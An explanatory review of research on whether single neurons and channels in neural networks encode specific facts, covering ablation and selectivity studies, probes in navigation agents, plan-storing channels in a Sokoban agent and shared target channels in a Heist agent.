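Gurnee and colleagues' first result is a reason for caution about the Capture the Flag neurons, which were identified in 100 games against one scripted opponent. A neuron that looks dedicated to one fact in those games might also respond to situations that rarely arise against that opponent. Recording it in games against stronger opponents, and in matches between copies of the agent, would be a stricter test of whether it responds only to that fact.

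A neuron can score highly for one feature and still respond to others, even in the original data. One language-model neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on a dataset in which titles were common relative to other text. But fewer than half of all its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, so "titles in general" described the neuron better.

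If one neuron predicts a feature poorly but several together predict it well, superposition is one possible explanation. Another is that the feature combines simpler features, each with its own neuron. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when our flag is stray and 0 otherwise, and a second neuron does the same for their flag. If each flag is stray 20% of the time, independently of the other, both are stray 4% of the time. Either neuron alone is then a poor detector of both flags being stray, because this is true only a fifth of the time that the neuron is active. But the two outputs sum to 2 only when both flags are stray, so a linear probe on both neurons detects this perfectly, even though nothing is in superposition.

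Jaderberg and colleagues published results for the FTW agent using either one unit or the whole hidden state. Probes limited to 2, 5 or 20 units would show how many units the agent spreads each fact across, and whether it represents "both flags are stray" with a combination of a few units.

### Are selective units important?

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks depend more on selective units than on others. Two of the researchers, Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz, also worked on the Capture the Flag study. The team used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last two are convolutional networks, where a "unit" means a whole channel,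 the grid of activations produced by applying the same weights at every position in the image.

They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then ablated each unit, holding its activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed on test images.

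A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digit network, which is close to zero. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In the ImageNet network too, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that their results might not apply to selectivity for features such as wheels or fur.

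Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides what a unit does. They ablated units in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. These results are compatible because an average loss of 0.2 percentage points over 365 classes adds up to 73 points, and a few badly damaged classes can account for most of that.

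The largest of 365 drops will look substantial partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by comparing units with random directions. They rotated a layer's activations at random, erased one of the rotated directions, and rotated the result back. Erasing a real unit generally harmed its worst-affected class more than erasing a random direction did. Individual units were therefore special to some extent, as the idea of a privileged basis predicts.

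Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the overall loss in accuracy, though they found that it predicts the largest loss in any one class well. Damage grew quickly when they removed several units at once. Ablating the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40%, while ablating random units made almost no difference.

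Ablation can also miss a fact that the network depends on. If three units encode the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some features of an image classifier were redundant in this way. The effect of ablating a neuron also depends on the size of the network. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a neuron that responds to French text, the prediction error on French rose by 8% in their smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In their largest model, which has about 524,000, ablating such a neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

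Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by changing how much selectivity networks learn in the first place. They added a term to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. Here are results for one type of network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

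| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as normal |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy, and the networks could lose two thirds of their selectivity without becoming less accurate. On CIFAR-10, another network lost nearly all its selectivity, and its accuracy dropped by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity always reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at α = 5.

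A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its code, as in the example of h₁ and h₂, so that weighted sums of units are selective instead of single units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted sums. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so rotation does not explain the result.

Leavitt and Morcos showed that these networks do not need to learn highly selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network that can do without a "bed" unit when trained under a penalty could still depend on that unit when trained normally. Their measure also concerns selectivity for classes, and "bed" is not one of the 365 kinds of place. A unit that responds to beds in bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms therefore has a lower class selectivity than one that responds only to bedrooms.

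All these ablation studies concern image classifiers or language models. An agent that must remember who has the flag may benefit more from a dedicated unit than a network that processes one photograph at a time. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report ablating their four neurons, so we don't know how important those neurons are.

The dispute suggests running such a test by comparing the agent's actions with and without the neuron at the moments when the teammate has the flag. Win rate would be a poor measure, for the same reason as overall accuracy. If the teammate carries the flag 10% of the time, and ablating the neuron changes the agent's action in 30% of those moments and at no other time, only 3% of all actions change.

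The replacement value also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. A unit in an LSTM's hidden state can take values between −1 and 1, so a neuron might be near −0.8 for "no" and near 0.8 for "yes". The rest of the network would then rarely receive a zero from that neuron, so setting it to its usual "no" value would be a cleaner test of whether the agent uses it.

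### Spatial cells and collision neurons in navigation agents

Neuroscientists have found several types of cell that respond to an animal's location. *Biologically-Based Computation* describes place cells, which fire at particular locations; boundary cells, which fire near the edges of an environment; and grid cells, which fire at points that form a hexagonal pattern across it. Some artificial networks develop similar units. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* describes a recurrent network that Kanitscheider and Fiete trained on tasks that require a map and an estimate of one's own position. The network developed representations resembling place cells, which change their preferred locations from one environment to another.

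Such a resemblance doesn't show that training to navigate produced the units. Suppose an agent receives its coordinates x and y as input. A unit with random weights can be active on one side of a line across the map. A second unit that is active only where the active sides of several such units overlap will respond to one region, like a place cell, even without training. In a search through hundreds of units, the best match may look convincing. As with probes, researchers can check for this by running the same search on untrained networks and comparing the results.

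The criterion for calling a unit spatial also matters. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* studies agents that navigate four environments with different landmarks, and tests whether each LSTM unit's average activation differs significantly between the four quarters of the space. This test is much less demanding than the 97% test in Capture the Flag, because a small but consistent difference is enough to pass. Even if no unit had any relation to location, about 13 of 256 units would pass at the usual 5% level unless the test corrected for the number of units.

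What can be concluded also depends on the training target. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, note that several earlier networks with grid-like units, including one by Banino and colleagues (2018), were trained directly to track their own position. Banino and colleagues then trained a navigation agent that used these representations. The grid-like units were therefore useful to an agent, but they are weak evidence that reward alone would produce them. Wijmans and colleagues left open whether agents trained only to navigate develop such units.

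Their own agents learned from a reward for approaching and reaching a goal in copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch, and at each step they received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. They still reached the goal in 95% of episodes in unfamiliar houses. The agents could detect an obstacle only by bumping into it, so the researchers tested whether the agents' memory recorded collisions. A linear probe reading that memory identified collisions with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

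A linear probe cannot easily read collisions from the agents' observations. A successful step forward moves the agent 0.25 metres in whatever direction it is facing, so the possible changes in position form a circle around zero. A step that a wall blocks completely lies at the centre, and no straight line can separate the centre from all the points on the circle. The network must have transformed its input to make collisions linearly decodable. Random weights might do part of this, so an untrained network would be a more informative comparison than guessing.

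Wijmans and colleagues then fitted a sparse probe and kept the 10 neurons with the largest weights out of 3,072. These 10 were enough to identify collisions with 96% accuracy, but other neurons may encode collisions equally well. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to give weight to one and little or none to the other.

The researchers also tested whether a map could be decoded from the same agents' memory, though they did not look for neurons specialized for maps. They trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory and scored each plan by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true free space overlap divided by the area that either covers. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones that followed the same paths. Training therefore made the layout much easier to decode, although the plans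 were far from exact.

To test whether this memory was useful, the researchers copied it into a second agent and sent that agent along the same route. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85% for path efficiency, compared with 63% for the first agent. In a fairer comparison, it scored 13 points higher than second agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained agent. This is good evidence that the memory as a whole holds useful spatial information, but it doesn't show what single neurons encode.

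Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map test on agents with a depth camera and found no conclusive evidence of maps. They suspect these agents could navigate by simpler means. If so, learning to navigate well does not inevitably produce spatial cells or maps.

### Channels that store a plan

Single units can explain behaviour when researchers know what changes them and what they affect. The best-developed example is a recurrent network that learned by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines this network, which has three layers with 32 channels each. Every channel has one activation for each square of the board.

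The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that they call path channels. These encode the future moves of both the agent and the boxes. When a path channel for "box moves right" is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels are most accurate for the next ten steps and others for moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is over.

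To test whether the network needs this stored plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the past values of selected channels at each step and let the network recompute them from what it could currently see:

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is a control in which the researchers erase the same number of path channels as other channels, and the path channels still matter more.

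The researchers also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86% of cases for the box-movement channels and in 53% for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Edits along the directions of linear probes worked in 83% of cases for boxes and 21% for the agent. The difference for boxes is within the margins of error, but the difference for the agent is large. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this is because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the agent's future moves, so part of each edit changes channels that do not affect those moves.

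They then traced how the plan forms. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Other weights make competing directions suppress one another. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" box channels in a puzzle with two equally good routes, the network kept both routes active instead of settling on one. After they strengthened the weights that extend paths, the agent solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks that they had trained independently.

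Even here, there is no single channel for each fact. Six channels encode boxes moving right, 29 combine two or more directions, and 21 of the non-path channels have no clear interpretation. The evidence for path channels comes from the erasures, the edits and the analysis of the weights. The published evidence for the Capture the Flag neurons consists of saliency maps and correlations with game facts, neither of which shows that the neurons affect the agent's actions.

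### One channel for several targets

A channel can also influence behaviour without being dedicated to one fact. In 2026, researchers trained a small network on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys to open locks, then takes a gem. They placed each of these four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and replayed the same walk towards it. Many channels responded to all four objects in almost the same pattern over time, but at a different level for each.

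A search for selective neurons would do badly on such a code. Suppose a channel's activation is 1 for the blue key, 2 for the green key, 3 for the red key and 4 for the gem. No single threshold separates the green key from the other three. Now suppose a second channel's activations are 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the same objects. Four times the first channel minus the second gives 3, 4, 3 and 0, which is highest for the green key. A linear probe can therefore identify the green key from two channels, neither of which is selective for it. In the real network, a probe on one of the middle layers identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy.

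The levels also affected the agent's choices. In a maze without locks, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time and still found its way through the maze. Their explanation is that activations in this layer start out strongly negative and rise as the agent collects objects, so adding a constant makes the game look further along than it is. However, subtracting 5.8 made the agent choose the red key 52% of the time, which this explanation does not predict. Such large shifts may also work by putting the network into states it never reaches in normal play.

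In an earlier study, a maze agent whose only target was a piece of cheese had channels dedicated to the cheese. Networks may share channels when they must handle several similar targets in turn, but two agents are too few to establish this. Capture the Flag also has similar objects, namely two flags and several players, so an agent could encode who holds which flag in shared units that a search for one neuron per fact would miss.
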